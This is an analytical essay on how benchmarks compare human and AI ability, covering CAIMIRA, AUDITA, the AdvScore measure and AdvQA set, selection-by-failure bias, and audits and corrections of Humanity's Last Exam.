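Suppose a human has an ability of 2 at interpreting indirect clues and 0 at history, a model has the reverse, and every difficulty is 1. On a question that is 80% indirect clues and 20% history, the human has a 65% chance of answering correctly and the model has a 35% chance. On a question that is 20% indirect clues and 80% history, the chances are reversed. A one-dimensional item response model can't describe this case, because with a single ability, whoever has the better chance on one question must have the better chance on all of them (unless γ is negative).

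CAIMIRA calculates a question's difficulties and weights from a numerical representation of its text, its answer and a summary of the answer's Wikipedia page. It can therefore predict how hard a question will be before anyone has answered it.

The data came from Protobowl, a website where people play quizbowl. Gor and colleagues turned the questions into 3,042 entries. The first entry for each question contained only the opening clue, and each later entry added another. They collected more than 300,000 responses from 155 experienced players and about 70 AI systems, ranging from search tools to GPT-4 Turbo. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers formed 20 "human agents" from them. Five of these were individuals, and the rest were groups of 5, 10 or 15 players in which a majority vote decided the answer.

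The predictions stopped improving much beyond five dimensions. Gor and colleagues named them after examining which questions scored highly on each:

| Dimension | Typical question | Who did well |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive recall | Describes fictional events or characters without naming them | Humans, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo |
| History and events | Asks who died of a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle | Large language models, often ahead of humans |
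| Scientific facts | Tests specialized concepts | Humans and large language models |
| Cultural records | Asks which well-known person did something | Easy for most answerers |
| Complex semantics | Describes a popular event in long, intricate sentences | Systems that search documents |

The names of the dimensions are interpretations, and they changed between drafts. An earlier draft by Gor, Zhou and colleagues, which covered about 30 AI systems, also found five dimensions but called them geography, culture and history, scientific reasoning, roundabout narration, and entity specificity. Indirect description favored people in both versions, so that finding is more credible than any of the labels.

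Some of the human advantage may come from teamwork, since Gor and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual players on complex abductive questions. They warn that the quizbowl questions had been public since 2011, so the strongest models might have seen them in training. Today's models are much stronger, so the human lead in 2024 may no longer exist.

If a writer fills an adversarial test with indirect descriptions, CAIMIRA can attribute a model's low score to difficulty with those descriptions rather than to a general lack of ability.

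But CAIMIRA still assumes that each question's difficulties are the same for everyone. If a person and a model score the same on all five abilities, it predicts the same chance of success for both on every question. It can't represent a trick that exploits a quirk of one model. A small rewording may fool the model while barely changing the numerical representation CAIMIRA uses to calculate difficulty. The identification problem also remains on each dimension. If every indirect description were harder for models by the same amount, CAIMIRA would instead give models lower ability scores for indirect description.

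### AUDITA and the gap on audio questions

Kabir and colleagues recently used the two-parameter model to compare humans and AI models on AUDITA, a set of 9,690 questions about sound recordings, such as naming a song's artist or the film that a theme comes from. About two-thirds use recordings from pub quiz and quizbowl collections, and the rest come from two existing audio tests. The human participants belonged to online trivia communities.

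| | Humans | Average of 18 models | Best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, written answers | 32.1% | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| Estimated ability, written answers | 0.05 | −2.9 | −1.7 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice | 60.2% | 15.7% | 39.2% |
| Estimated ability, multiple choice | 0.08 | −2.5 | −1.4 |

(The separate scores that Kabir and colleagues list for written answers average 6.9%, not 8.9%.)

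The gap is large, but most of the models in the average are small. Sixteen of the 18 were openly available, with language components of roughly 4 to 13 billion parameters. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were leading commercial models. On written answers, the gap in ability shrinks from about 3 units to 1.7 when people are compared with Gemini alone. Newer models might reduce it further.

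Nobody wrote AUDITA's questions to defeat a particular model, so they resemble anchors in that respect. But the multiple-choice results suggest that the questions still aren't equally hard for humans and models of the same ability. The models averaged 15.7% on questions with four options, where random guessing gives 25%. Kabir and colleagues think the models systematically preferred plausible wrong options, which an AI system wrote and a human checked.

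The two-parameter model does not account for guessing, so it can only treat a score below chance as very low ability. On a question with θ = 0 and γ = 1, someone who guessed at random would appear to have an ability of −1.1, well above the average model's −2.5. If the wrong options attract models more than people, the questions are harder for models than for people of equal ability, and the analysis has counted that extra difficulty as a lack of ability.

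There are too few human answers to check this question by question. Kabir and colleagues collected 1,517, fewer than one for every six questions. If each model answered every question, the models' answers outnumber the humans' by more than 100 to 1, so the difficulty estimates mostly reflect what is hard for models. Most questions have too few human answers to estimate a separate difficulty for people.

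Kabir and colleagues also report that people did better on the questions from the two existing tests, and that the gap between people and models was smaller on those questions. They rely more on short, easily recognized sounds, while the trivia questions often require cultural knowledge as well as careful listening. The estimated difference of 3 units is therefore specific to this mixture of questions and these models. Part of it may come from questions being harder for models in particular, which the analysis treated as lower ability.

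## AdvScore, a measure of how adversarial a test is

In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung and colleagues propose AdvScore, a single number that measures how adversarial a test is. A positive score means that skilled people are more likely than skilled models to answer the questions correctly, and a negative score means the opposite. The calculation uses the two-parameter model, so it also assumes that each question has the same difficulty for everyone.

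### How the score works

The two-parameter model first estimates an ability (β) for each answerer, and a difficulty (θ) and discrimination (γ) for each question. People and AI models count as skilled if their ability is above the average for their own group in the study. The mean ability of the skilled people (βₕ) then represents humans, and that of the skilled AI models (βₘ) represents AI.

A question's margin, μ, is the difference between the two representatives' chances of answering it correctly:

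μ = P(correct at βₕ) − P(correct at βₘ)

In the first example from the previous section, βₕ = 1, βₘ = 0.5, θ = 0.5 and γ = 2. The chances were 73% and 50%, so μ = 0.23.

Badly written questions could inflate the margin, so Sung and colleagues reduce it when expert humans disagree. Experts are people whose ability is more than one standard deviation above the human average. The discount, δ, is the average distance between each expert's chance of success and the experts' mean chance. If there are two experts, with abilities of 1.5 and 2, their chances are 88% and 95%, and δ = 0.036. Dividing the margin by 1 + δ lowers it from 0.231 to 0.223.

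The last component, κ, is a bonus for questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. It uses Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an answer reveals about the answerer's ability. If the chance of a correct answer is p, the information is γ²p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50% and the answer is hardest to predict. Sung and colleagues integrate this over all possible abilities to get a total, I, then set κ = 1 − e^(−I).

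The integral turns out to equal γ. As ability rises, p rises at the rate dp/dβ = γp(1 − p), so the information is γ times that rate, and p rises from 0 to 1 in all:

∫ γ²p(1 − p) dβ = γ ∫ (dp/dβ) dβ = γ × (1 − 0) = γ

Therefore κ = 1 − exp(−γ), and the question's difficulty has no effect on it. In the example, κ = 1 − exp(−2) = 0.86. The full score is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ) = 0.231 / 1.036 × 1.865 = 0.42

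A test's AdvScore is the average over its questions, and it must lie between −2 and 2.

*Creating and Evaluating Human-grounded AI Tools for Challenging and Trustworthy Text* (Sung, 2025), a dissertation that includes the same work, gives the components for two real questions. One asks which compass direction appears in no US state's name (east). Its components are μ = 0.142, δ = 0.097 and κ = 0.760, which give an AdvScore of 0.23, although the dissertation prints 0.250. The other asks which country has the world's largest desalination plant. Its components are μ = −0.192, δ = 0.147 and κ = 0.98, which give −0.33, matching the printed score.

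### What the discount and the bonus respond to

The discount is supposed to lower the scores of ambiguous questions. Sung and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Georgia, which could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. They expect such a question to have a γ near 0, which gives everyone about a 50% chance of answering correctly, whatever their ability. But if every expert has the same chance, δ is 0 and there is no discount. The question still scores close to 0, but only because the low γ also makes the margin tiny.

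Questions with a high γ and a difficulty close to the experts' abilities have the largest δ, because small differences in ability then produce large differences in the chance of success. When researchers have picked the experts by hand, Sung and colleagues use those experts' responses directly. If δ in that case measures the spread of right and wrong answers, it is 0 for a question that every expert misses, even if they miss it because the reference answer is wrong.

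The discount is also small. The average deviation of a set of probabilities can't exceed 0.5, so δ can't remove more than a third of the margin. For example, one question asks for the color of the sky in Ivan Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*. The reference answer is orange, but the sky has several colors. Sung attributes the question's modest score of 0.188 to a high δ of 0.106, but without the discount the score would have been only 0.208.

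Discrimination (γ) matters much more because it affects both the bonus and the margin. With abilities of 1 and 0.5 and a difficulty of 0.75, raising γ from 1 to 2 increases the margin from 0.12 to 0.24 and the score (ignoring δ) from 0.20 to 0.46. A question can have a high γ simply because people answer it and machines don't, so AdvScore may count the same gap twice.

### How Sung and colleagues made AdvQA

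Sung and colleagues created the AdvQA question set to go with the measure. It began with 399 questions from a writing competition in spring 2023, apparently the one in which trivia experts and students took part. Writers had to produce a fixed number of questions on each of ten topics, including art, science, sports and "lifestyle".

A writer chose an answer, such as Apple Inc., and the interface opened its Wikipedia page. As the writer typed a question, the interface showed the responses of search systems and small language models and highlighted the words that most influenced a prediction. In a question about Apple, for instance, replacing "company" might be the best way to change the prediction.

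An expert editor then revised the questions and removed some. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts played the remaining questions against computer systems, and the organizers dropped those that the players criticized as badly posed. This left 182 questions. The teams gave 780 answers, and 165 crowdworkers brought the total to 1,839, or about ten per question. The organizers gave $1,100 in gift cards to the writers with the highest AdvScores and to the most skilled players.

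The most common techniques in the finished set were combining familiar clues (57 questions) and requiring several steps of reasoning (50). Sung and colleagues identify common sense and lifestyle topics as particular weaknesses of models, but only eight questions relied on common sense and 11 were about lifestyle. One lifestyle question requires subtracting four from the number in the name of the group of colleges that includes Barnard and Smith (the Seven Sisters) to get the title of a play, *Three Sisters*. Sung and colleagues call the question's score of 0.27 notably high, though the average for AdvQA is 0.31.

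### Scores for four question sets

Sung and colleagues compared AdvQA with three older sets. TrickMe consists of the trivia questions that Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues collected. FM2 contains factual claims to be judged true or false. Bamboogle contains two-step general knowledge questions, such as naming the father of the father of psychoanalysis. Ten models, ranging from a 2020 search system to GPT-4 and Llama 3, answered all four sets.

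| Question set | Margin (μ) | Discount (δ) | Bonus (κ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

(The article's text gives TrickMe's margin as 0.13, which is its overall score. The components in the table reproduce all four scores to within about 0.01.)

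AdvQA's margin is nearly twice TrickMe's, and its larger bonus widens the lead. The two sets with the highest κ also have the highest δ, as one would expect if δ mainly reflects steep curves rather than ambiguity. If all the questions in a set had the same discrimination, a κ of 0.93 would correspond to a γ of about 2.7, and FM2's κ of 0.22 to a γ of only 0.25. FM2's κ may be low partly because its questions are true-or-false, so someone who guesses is right half the time.

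The people who answered also differed between datasets. Trivia teams and crowdworkers answered AdvQA. For Bamboogle, Sung and colleagues relied on 165 crowdworkers, who gave 10,391 answers, although the article's abstract reports only 9,347 human answers for the whole study. The FM2 answers came from another team's fact-checking experiment. "Skilled" always means above average for the group in question, so a skilled crowdworker and a skilled trivia team may differ greatly in ability.

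In the worked example, replacing the human representative with one whose ability is 0 would change the margin from 0.23 to −0.23, even with the same question and model. Bamboogle's negative score could therefore mean that its questions are easy for models, that its human answerers were weaker, or both. A panel of trivia experts might have produced a positive score.

The choice of models matters in the same way, since adding a weak model can make a test look more adversarial. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1. Only the third is above average, so βₘ = 1, and the margin against a human with βₕ = 1 is zero. If the researchers add a fourth model with an ability of −3 and the other abilities stay the same, the average falls to −0.75 and two models count as skilled. βₘ then drops to 0.5, and the example question's margin rises to 0.23.

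### Why every question gets the same sign

When γ is positive, higher ability always means a better chance of success. If βₕ is above βₘ, the human representative has the better chance on every question in the analysis, so μ is always positive. If βₕ is lower, μ is always negative. A question's parameters can change only the size of the margin. The table shows this for βₕ = 1, βₘ = 0 and γ = 2.

| Difficulty (θ) | Human's chance | Model's chance | Margin (μ) |
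|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.02 |

The discount and the bonus can't reverse the sign either, because 1 + δ and 1 + κ are both positive. Sung suggests that a high δ can help make a score negative, but the formula rules this out.

This conclusion depends on each answerer having a single ability. The article's appendix and the notes accompanying the code, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *AdvScore*, both describe a model with 2N + M parameters for N questions and M answerers. That allows a difficulty and a discrimination for each question and one ability for each answerer. Both also specify an assumption that keeps γ positive. One code file has "mirt" in its name, a common abbreviation for multidimensional item response theory, so a version with several abilities may exist. But the published results fit the single-ability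 description. Every AdvQA question has a positive score, and Sung lists Bamboogle questions with strongly negative scores even though people answered them correctly more often than models did:

| Bamboogle question | People correct | Models correct | Margin implied by the score | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding date of the university where scientists discovered plutonium | 45% | 17% | −0.21 | −0.37 |
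| Father of the father of observational astronomy | 32% | 17% | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Third letter of the US military's top-level internet domain | 52% | 33% | −0.20 | −0.34 |

(The implied margins come from dividing each score by 1 + κ and multiplying by 1 + δ. The dissertation's own column for μ contains the observed difference between people and models, from which its scores don't follow.)

Sung treats these cases as evidence that raw success rates are a poor guide to whether a question is adversarial, but the single scale explains them better. The skilled models had a higher estimated ability than the skilled crowdworkers on Bamboogle as a whole, so the calculation predicted that they would do better on every question, including those on which models did worse. On the plutonium question, the predicted margin was −0.21 and the observed difference was +0.29. A question aimed at models would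 produce a mismatch like this, and AdvScore discards it. The comparison is rough, since few models answered and the observed rates include unskilled answerers, but such mismatches would be a sensible place to look for group-specific difficulty.

The reverse happens on AdvQA. In their earlier article on the 2023 competition, Sung and colleagues estimated separate difficulties for humans and machines and found that 13% of the 184 edited questions stumped only the humans. AdvQA seems to be almost the same set, since both articles start from 399 questions and include one about the Gilbert Islands. Yet all 182 questions in AdvQA have positive AdvScores. Among the questions that stumped only machines in the earlier analysis, the Gilbert Islands question had the largest gap between human and machine difficulty, but its AdvScore is 0.05, about a sixth of AdvQA's average. The later analysis used more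 and stronger models, which may explain some of these differences, but the two methods also measure different things.

AdvScore therefore measures the gap between two groups on a set of questions. It can't identify which questions were successfully aimed at models, or show whether the gap comes from such questions or from a general difference in ability. A statistical model with several abilities would remove the restriction on the margins' signs. In the earlier example from CAIMIRA, the method of Gor and colleagues, the human had a 65% chance and the AI model a 35% chance on a question about indirect clues, and the reverse on a question about history, so the margins would be 0.30 and −0.30. Sung recommends such statistical models for a fuller analysis of what makes questions adversarial.

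### The missing writer

The formula has no term for the person who wrote the question. In an earlier example, a human and a model both had an ability of 1, and writers used tricks that made questions 2 units harder for the model. A novice's tricks worked on 10% of the questions and an expert's on 90%. If an analyst again assumes that θ = 1 and γ = 1 for every question, the margin is 0.04 for the novice's set and 0.34 for the expert's. With the bonus, the AdvScores are 0.06 and 0.56.

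Both numbers are reasonable descriptions of the question sets, and someone choosing a set to challenge models might well prefer the expert's. But the numbers are misleading as evidence about humans and models, because the two answerers are equally able and only the writer has changed. AdvQA's lead over TrickMe could likewise reflect better writers, stricter editing, different human answerers or a mix of these.

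### The earlier formula for scoring writers

In the article on the 2023 competition, Sung and colleagues had proposed a different formula, which scores everything a writer submitted:

Writer's score = number of questions × (gap + discrimination + spread) / 3

The gap is the average of |θₕ − θₘ|, where θₕ is a question's difficulty for humans and θₘ its difficulty for machines. Discrimination is the average γ. Spread measures how much the questions vary in difficulty for humans, since a good set should challenge both beginners and experts. Sung and colleagues standardize each component so that its average across writers is zero.

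Because this formula uses a separate difficulty for each group, it can detect a question that is unusually hard for one of them, which AdvScore can't do. However, it takes the absolute value of the gap between the difficulties, so the result doesn't show which group found the question harder. A question with θₕ = −0.5 and θₘ = 0.5 is easier for people, and one with θₕ = 0.5 and θₘ = −0.5 is easier for machines, but both have a gap of 1. The question about an Adidas Yeezy design would have helped its writer even though it stumped only the humans. According to a footnote, difficulty for computers should be as high as possible, so the intention was clearly to reward questions that defeat machines.

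Removing the absolute value bars would restore the direction of the gap, but the two sets of difficulties would still need a common zero point, which anchor questions could provide. Without one, a gap of 1 might partly reflect where each set's zero was placed.

Multiplying by the number of questions also rewards good writers for writing more and weak writers for writing less. The components average zero across writers, so some writers have a negative average. A writer whose components average 0.5 scores 5 with ten questions and 10 with twenty, but one whose components average −0.5 drops from −5 to −10. This incentive may be sensible in a competition, but the multiplication makes total scores hard to compare.

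### What such prizes encourage

Paying writers by AdvScore is better than paying them for every question that defeats a model. A question so vague that nobody can answer it has a perfect fooling rate, but its margin is close to zero because people fail too. The questions that earn the most have a high γ and a difficulty between the abilities of models and people. To write one, a writer must consider what people know as well as what models miss.

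However, the gap between humans and models depends on which people answer the questions. A writer who expects American trivia players can widen it with references those players recognize, and it may not hold for other people. The prizes also go to whoever produces the widest gap. That is a reasonable way to find challenging questions, but a gap that writers were rewarded for widening is a poor estimate of how far apart humans and models usually are.

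The 2023 competition doesn't show how writers respond to either formula. Two articles by Sung and colleagues describe rewarding writers, one by the earlier formula and the other by AdvScore, but the questions were written before either article appeared. Both scores require answers from people, so writers could not watch them change as they revised a question. Sung confirms that nobody computed AdvScore while the questions were being written. Writers instead saw a label reading "Fooled This Machine" when a system's answer was wrong. Their immediate incentive was to defeat those particular systems. Editors and players had to catch the bad questions afterward, and more than half of the 399 were discarded.

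Writers also saw a diversity score on a leaderboard and suggestions of countries that were underrepresented in their questions. The scoring formula did not include this kind of diversity, and Sung and colleagues report no significant change in the countries covered. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether a prize would have changed this.

### Limitations that Sung and colleagues acknowledge

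AdvScore needs human answers to the same questions the models answer, so the researchers could compare only sets that already had human answers or for which they could collect them. Sung and colleagues also point out that AdvScore ignores how confident a model is, so it treats an unsure wrong answer the same as a confident one. They used the measure to track the four sets from 2020 to 2024, but say it is hard to identify exactly why models improved.

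In the earlier article, Sung and colleagues warn that adversarial collection may obscure models' errors instead of revealing the patterns behind them. They suggest collecting questions in a way that measures how hard each of several machines is to stump, and comparing the results.

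## Human answerers and faulty questions

Study design affects human scores as well as model scores. Researchers decide who answers, how much time and help those people get, and often which questions to drop because people got them wrong.

### Filtering on both sides

Many adversarial tests drop both the questions that the target model answers correctly and those that other people can't answer. Together, these filters can create a large gap in scores between equally able people and models.

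Suppose writers draft 2,000 questions. Each is either easy or hard for people and either easy or hard for the model, with 500 questions in each of the four combinations. People and the model each have a 90% chance of answering a question correctly if it is easy for them and a 10% chance if it is hard, so both score 50% on average. The model and one person (the checker) each answer every question once, and the researchers keep only the questions that the checker gets right and the model gets wrong.

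| Type of question | Drafts | Chance of being kept | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 500 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 45 |
| Easy for people, hard for the model | 500 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 405 |
| Hard for people, easy for the model | 500 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 5 |
| Hard for both | 500 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 45 |

Of the 500 kept questions, 450 are easy for people and 450 are hard for the model. If new people take the test and the model tries again, the two sides are no longer level:

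| Filter | Questions kept | New people's score | Model's score on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Model must fail | 1,000 | 50% | 18% |
| Checker must succeed | 1,000 | 82% | 50% |
| Both | 500 | 82% | 18% |

The two filters turn a tie into a 64-point gap, and each contributes half. If the researchers used the checker's answers as the human baseline, humans would score 100% and the AI 0%.

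The built-in gap depends on how strongly a question's difficulty for people correlates with its difficulty for the model. With a correlation of 0.5, people would score 74% and the model 26%. If exactly the same questions were hard for both, the filters would cancel out and both would still score 50%.

A less strict human check also narrows the gap. *Beat the AI* drops a question only if all three checkers miss it. In the example, this rule keeps almost every question that is easy for people and 27% of the hard ones, so new people score 73% instead of 82%.

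Dropping the human filter would be risky because it catches faulty questions. Test makers could instead show experts the reference answer and ask whether it is right. Experts can often confirm an answer they could not have produced, so hard but sound questions stay in the test. The check works only if the experts have enough time and know the subject.

### Who answers, and under what conditions

*LEXam* (2025), a test of legal reasoning built from 340 law exams, compares two people on 30 multiple-choice questions about Swiss law. A law student at bachelor's level got 60% right and a jurist at doctoral level got 80%. Two equally able people would differ by that much roughly one time in eight, so this is weak evidence about the effect of legal training. But whether a model that scored 70% beat the human baseline would depend on which of the two people was used.

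LEXam calls a direct comparison between human and model written answers inappropriate. Law students usually work under strict time limits and learn to write concisely, while models have no such limits. The AI graders' instructions were also written for model answers, and human experts agreed less with the graders' scores when people had written the answers. Writing new instructions for human answers would have meant marking people and models by different standards.

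LEXam also covers more areas of law than any one student is expected to study. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, addressed this problem by matching people to questions in their own specialty. The researchers recruited the baseline group separately from the experts who built the test, and 74% of its members held doctorates. Each person answered once unaided and once with the same background information that the models received. The result shows how well specialists do in their own fields, which is a much higher standard than having one scientist answer questions in every field, as the model must.

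Letting people work together raises the human baseline again. Suppose three people each know 40% of the answers and their gaps in knowledge are unrelated. Between them they know 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Real teammates' gaps overlap more than this, and they may not recognize which of them is right, but a team's score is still a poor measure of what its average member knows.

### Why selection by failure collects faults

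Selecting questions that models get wrong tends to keep faulty questions. In the study by Phang and colleagues, adversarial filtering favored questions with disputed labels. If the reference answer is wrong, a model is marked correct only when it makes the same mistake as the writer. Ambiguous questions also survive when models choose a defensible answer that the writer did not have in mind.

Test makers can use this pattern to find mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys, both in the same high school exam, and one of those keys listed two sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions were sound but very hard, depended on images, or referred to other questions that the models could not see. An ordinary exam has few questions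 that nearly every model misses, but an adversarial test consists largely of them, so checking them all would mean rereading most of the test.

Writers have little reason to look again, because the interface counts their own mistakes as successes, as it did twice in the 2022 contest.

### How the organizers built Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects, from ancient inscriptions to the anatomy of hummingbirds. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data, organized it. Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, and co-authorship of the paper to everyone whose question was accepted.

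Before a writer could submit a question, several leading models tried it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, give the rule for each format. An exact-answer question had to stump every model, and a multiple-choice question had to stump all but one, since a model could guess correctly by luck. (The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes the second rule differently: the models had to do worse on average than random guessing.)

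The *Nature* article counts more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 stumped the models and went to human reviewers. This filter can greatly increase the share of faulty questions. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer, and all of those stumped the models, 2,100 of the 13,000 questions would be faulty, or 16%. The calculation is rough because one question could account for several attempts, but it shows that the exam could contain many errors even if its writers were careful.

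Human reviewers then had to find the faults. According to Scale AI, they came from its Outlier platform and all had a graduate degree in their field. They scored questions against a rubric and helped writers improve them. About 6,000 candidate questions passed the first round. But Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. Many questions draw on highly specialized research, and five minutes may not be enough to understand them. No rule required a second person to reach the writer's answer, so the exam largely avoids the human half of the two-sided filter and loses the protection against faults that this half provides.

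The organizers knew about this weakness. After the release, they offered rewards for reports of errors and recruited university students to work through a sample of questions in full. They also removed questions that a model could answer by searching the web. Scale AI says that these removals and other feedback reduced the public set from 2,700 questions to 2,500.

### The audits and the organizers' replies

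In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI systems to search scientific literature, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research conflicted with about 29% of the answers, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

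Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. Their audit of a sample of the public questions had found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, and a further review of a subset in biology, chemistry and health found a rate of about 18%. They argue that one reviewer is not enough, because a second sometimes knew of an old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the disputed answer. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the 18% would have been 25%, not far from FutureHouse's figure, so much of the disagreement between the two audits is about what counts as an error.

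Phan and colleagues also point out that some answers come from the question writers' hands-on research and won't appear in the literature. Such an answer may well be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* article's statement that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". Finally, Phan and colleagues argue that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, while outside reviewers looked for an answer that would be correct even without the options. That is fair, but only 24% of the exam is multiple-choice.

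Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) separately checked physics questions because they needed reliable ones for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a study of how well AI models find mistakes in reasoning. They selected 99 text-only, multi-step questions with exact answers and found that the reference answer was wrong or physically impossible in 16. They reported these 16 to the organizers. The check was not hostile, since Yeadon had contributed to the exam.

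Some of the other questions had no single right answer. One used Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of cycles it can survive, and the answer depended on a maximum number of cycles that the question did not give. The writer assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that used it would be marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

| Audit | Questions | Share with a disputed or wrong answer |
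|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | 29% |
| Organizers' general audit | Sample of the public set | 15.4% |
| Organizers' targeted review | Biology, chemistry and health subset | About 18% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | 16% |

The audits cover different subjects and use different standards, so they don't give a single error rate for the exam. The physics sample alone is consistent with an error rate of about 10% to 25%. But even by the lowest figure in the table, roughly one answer in seven is open to dispute.

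### What happens when experts correct the questions

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, tried to repair the whole exam in *HLE-Verified* (2026). Outside experts checked each question and answer, several models attempted the question eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether to accept it unchanged. Two teams then independently proposed corrections to the faulty questions that seemed repairable, and experts chose between these or combined them.

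The reviewers accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up about three-quarters of the exam, but not all of them were wrong. Many revisions affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. The uncertain group includes questions outside the reviewers' expertise, and engineering and humanities problems often ended up there because nobody could settle them, not because anyone had found an error.

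One corrected question concerns speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target accepts a proposal when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, because hardware introduces tiny numerical differences, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%. A model that gave the correct answer would have been marked wrong, which would have helped get the question accepted.

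Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The two middle columns cover only questions whose wording or reference answer changed.

| Model | Whole exam, before → after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after | Other questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 19% | 49% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 20% | 50% | 46% |
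| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 14% | 52% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% → 38% | 14% | 48% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 8% | 47% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 8% | 43% | 24% |

Zhai and colleagues put the overall gains at 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained more. The models' ranking on the whole exam did not change. The faults therefore distorted the models' scores much more than their ranking, as one would expect of questions that nearly every model was bound to miss.

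The last column is not in their article. The models gained an average of about 9 points on the whole exam and 34 on the corrected questions, which implies that the corrected questions make up roughly 26% of the text-only exam. The models' scores on the rest can be calculated from that share. After the corrections, every model scored higher on the corrected questions than on the others, and the weaker models scored much higher. Many of the corrected questions were probably never very hard, and passed the original filter because the models' answers were compared with a wrong one.

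Part of the difference may come from the repair process. The reviewers saw answers from leading models, which could have led them to favor corrections that match the answers models tend to give. The "other" group also still includes the unresolved questions, and any errors in them lower its scores. The process shows no sign of having favored Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, which gained slightly less than average.

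### Has anyone sat the exam?

No group of people appears to have taken Humanity's Last Exam to set a human baseline. Neither Phan and colleagues nor the *Nature* article gives a human score. The students in the organizers' audit came closest, because they solved questions in full. But their job was to find errors, which they discussed with the organizers and the original writers until everyone agreed. The organizers published a disagreement rate instead of a score.

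The *Nature* article nevertheless concludes that there is a "marked gap" between language models and the "expert human frontier". Texas A&M University (2026), where one of the contributors works, goes further, saying that the exam "highlights how much knowledge remains uniquely human". The human side of these comparisons is, in effect, nearly 1,000 specialists who each answered the questions they had written. Their answers are the answer key, so they score 100% even on the questions they got wrong.

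Any real person would score far below 100%. Somebody who knew one of a hundred equally sized subjects perfectly and got nothing else right would score 1%. A panel of specialists matched to the questions, as in SciPredict, would do much better, but it would lose points on the same faulty reference answers as the models. If 16% of the reference answers were wrong, a panel that made no mistakes would score about 84%. Comparing models with an imaginary human score of 100% counts those errors only against the models.

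The models' low scores at launch are also weak evidence of a gap, because the organizers had rejected questions that leading models could answer. The *Nature* article acknowledges that the scores are low "partially by design". Experts may still have an advantage in their own fields, but the exam has not measured it. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the exam's subject scores, which people use to rank models although hardly anyone has tested whether the subjects correspond to separate abilities.

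### Questions written for cooperation

In their May 2026 study of the two 2025 trivia tournaments, Gor and colleagues examined how well people cooperate with AI. Nine teams, totaling 23 experienced players, chose their AI teammates from 16 systems. On the three-part bonus questions, each team gave its own answer, then saw the answers of two AI teammates and settled on a final one.

| Who answered | Correct |
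|---|---|
| People, before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI systems, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AI systems | 77.6% |
| People or at least one AI system | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

(The final figure can exceed the one above it because teams sometimes found a new answer after discussion.)

The final answers were better than those of either side alone, and Gor and colleagues describe the cooperation as mostly working. But the writers had designed the bonus questions so that neither side could easily succeed alone and each side's strengths would make up for the other's blind spots. The rounds had themes to match, such as music and spatial reasoning. Some questions therefore suited people and others suited AI because of the design, so this difference is not a finding about the two groups.

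At least one AI system correctly answered 38.4% of all questions that people missed (81.2 − 42.8), while people correctly answered only 3.6% of all questions that both AI systems missed. If the two sides' successes had been unrelated, at least one side would have been right on 87% of the questions (1 − 0.572 × 0.224). The actual figure was 81.2%, so people and AI tended to succeed on the same questions despite the writers' efforts to separate them.

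The people contributed more by judging answers than by supplying them. When they did not know the answer, they usually recognized which AI system to trust. This ability accounts for most of the difference between the final score and the score from picking an AI answer at random.

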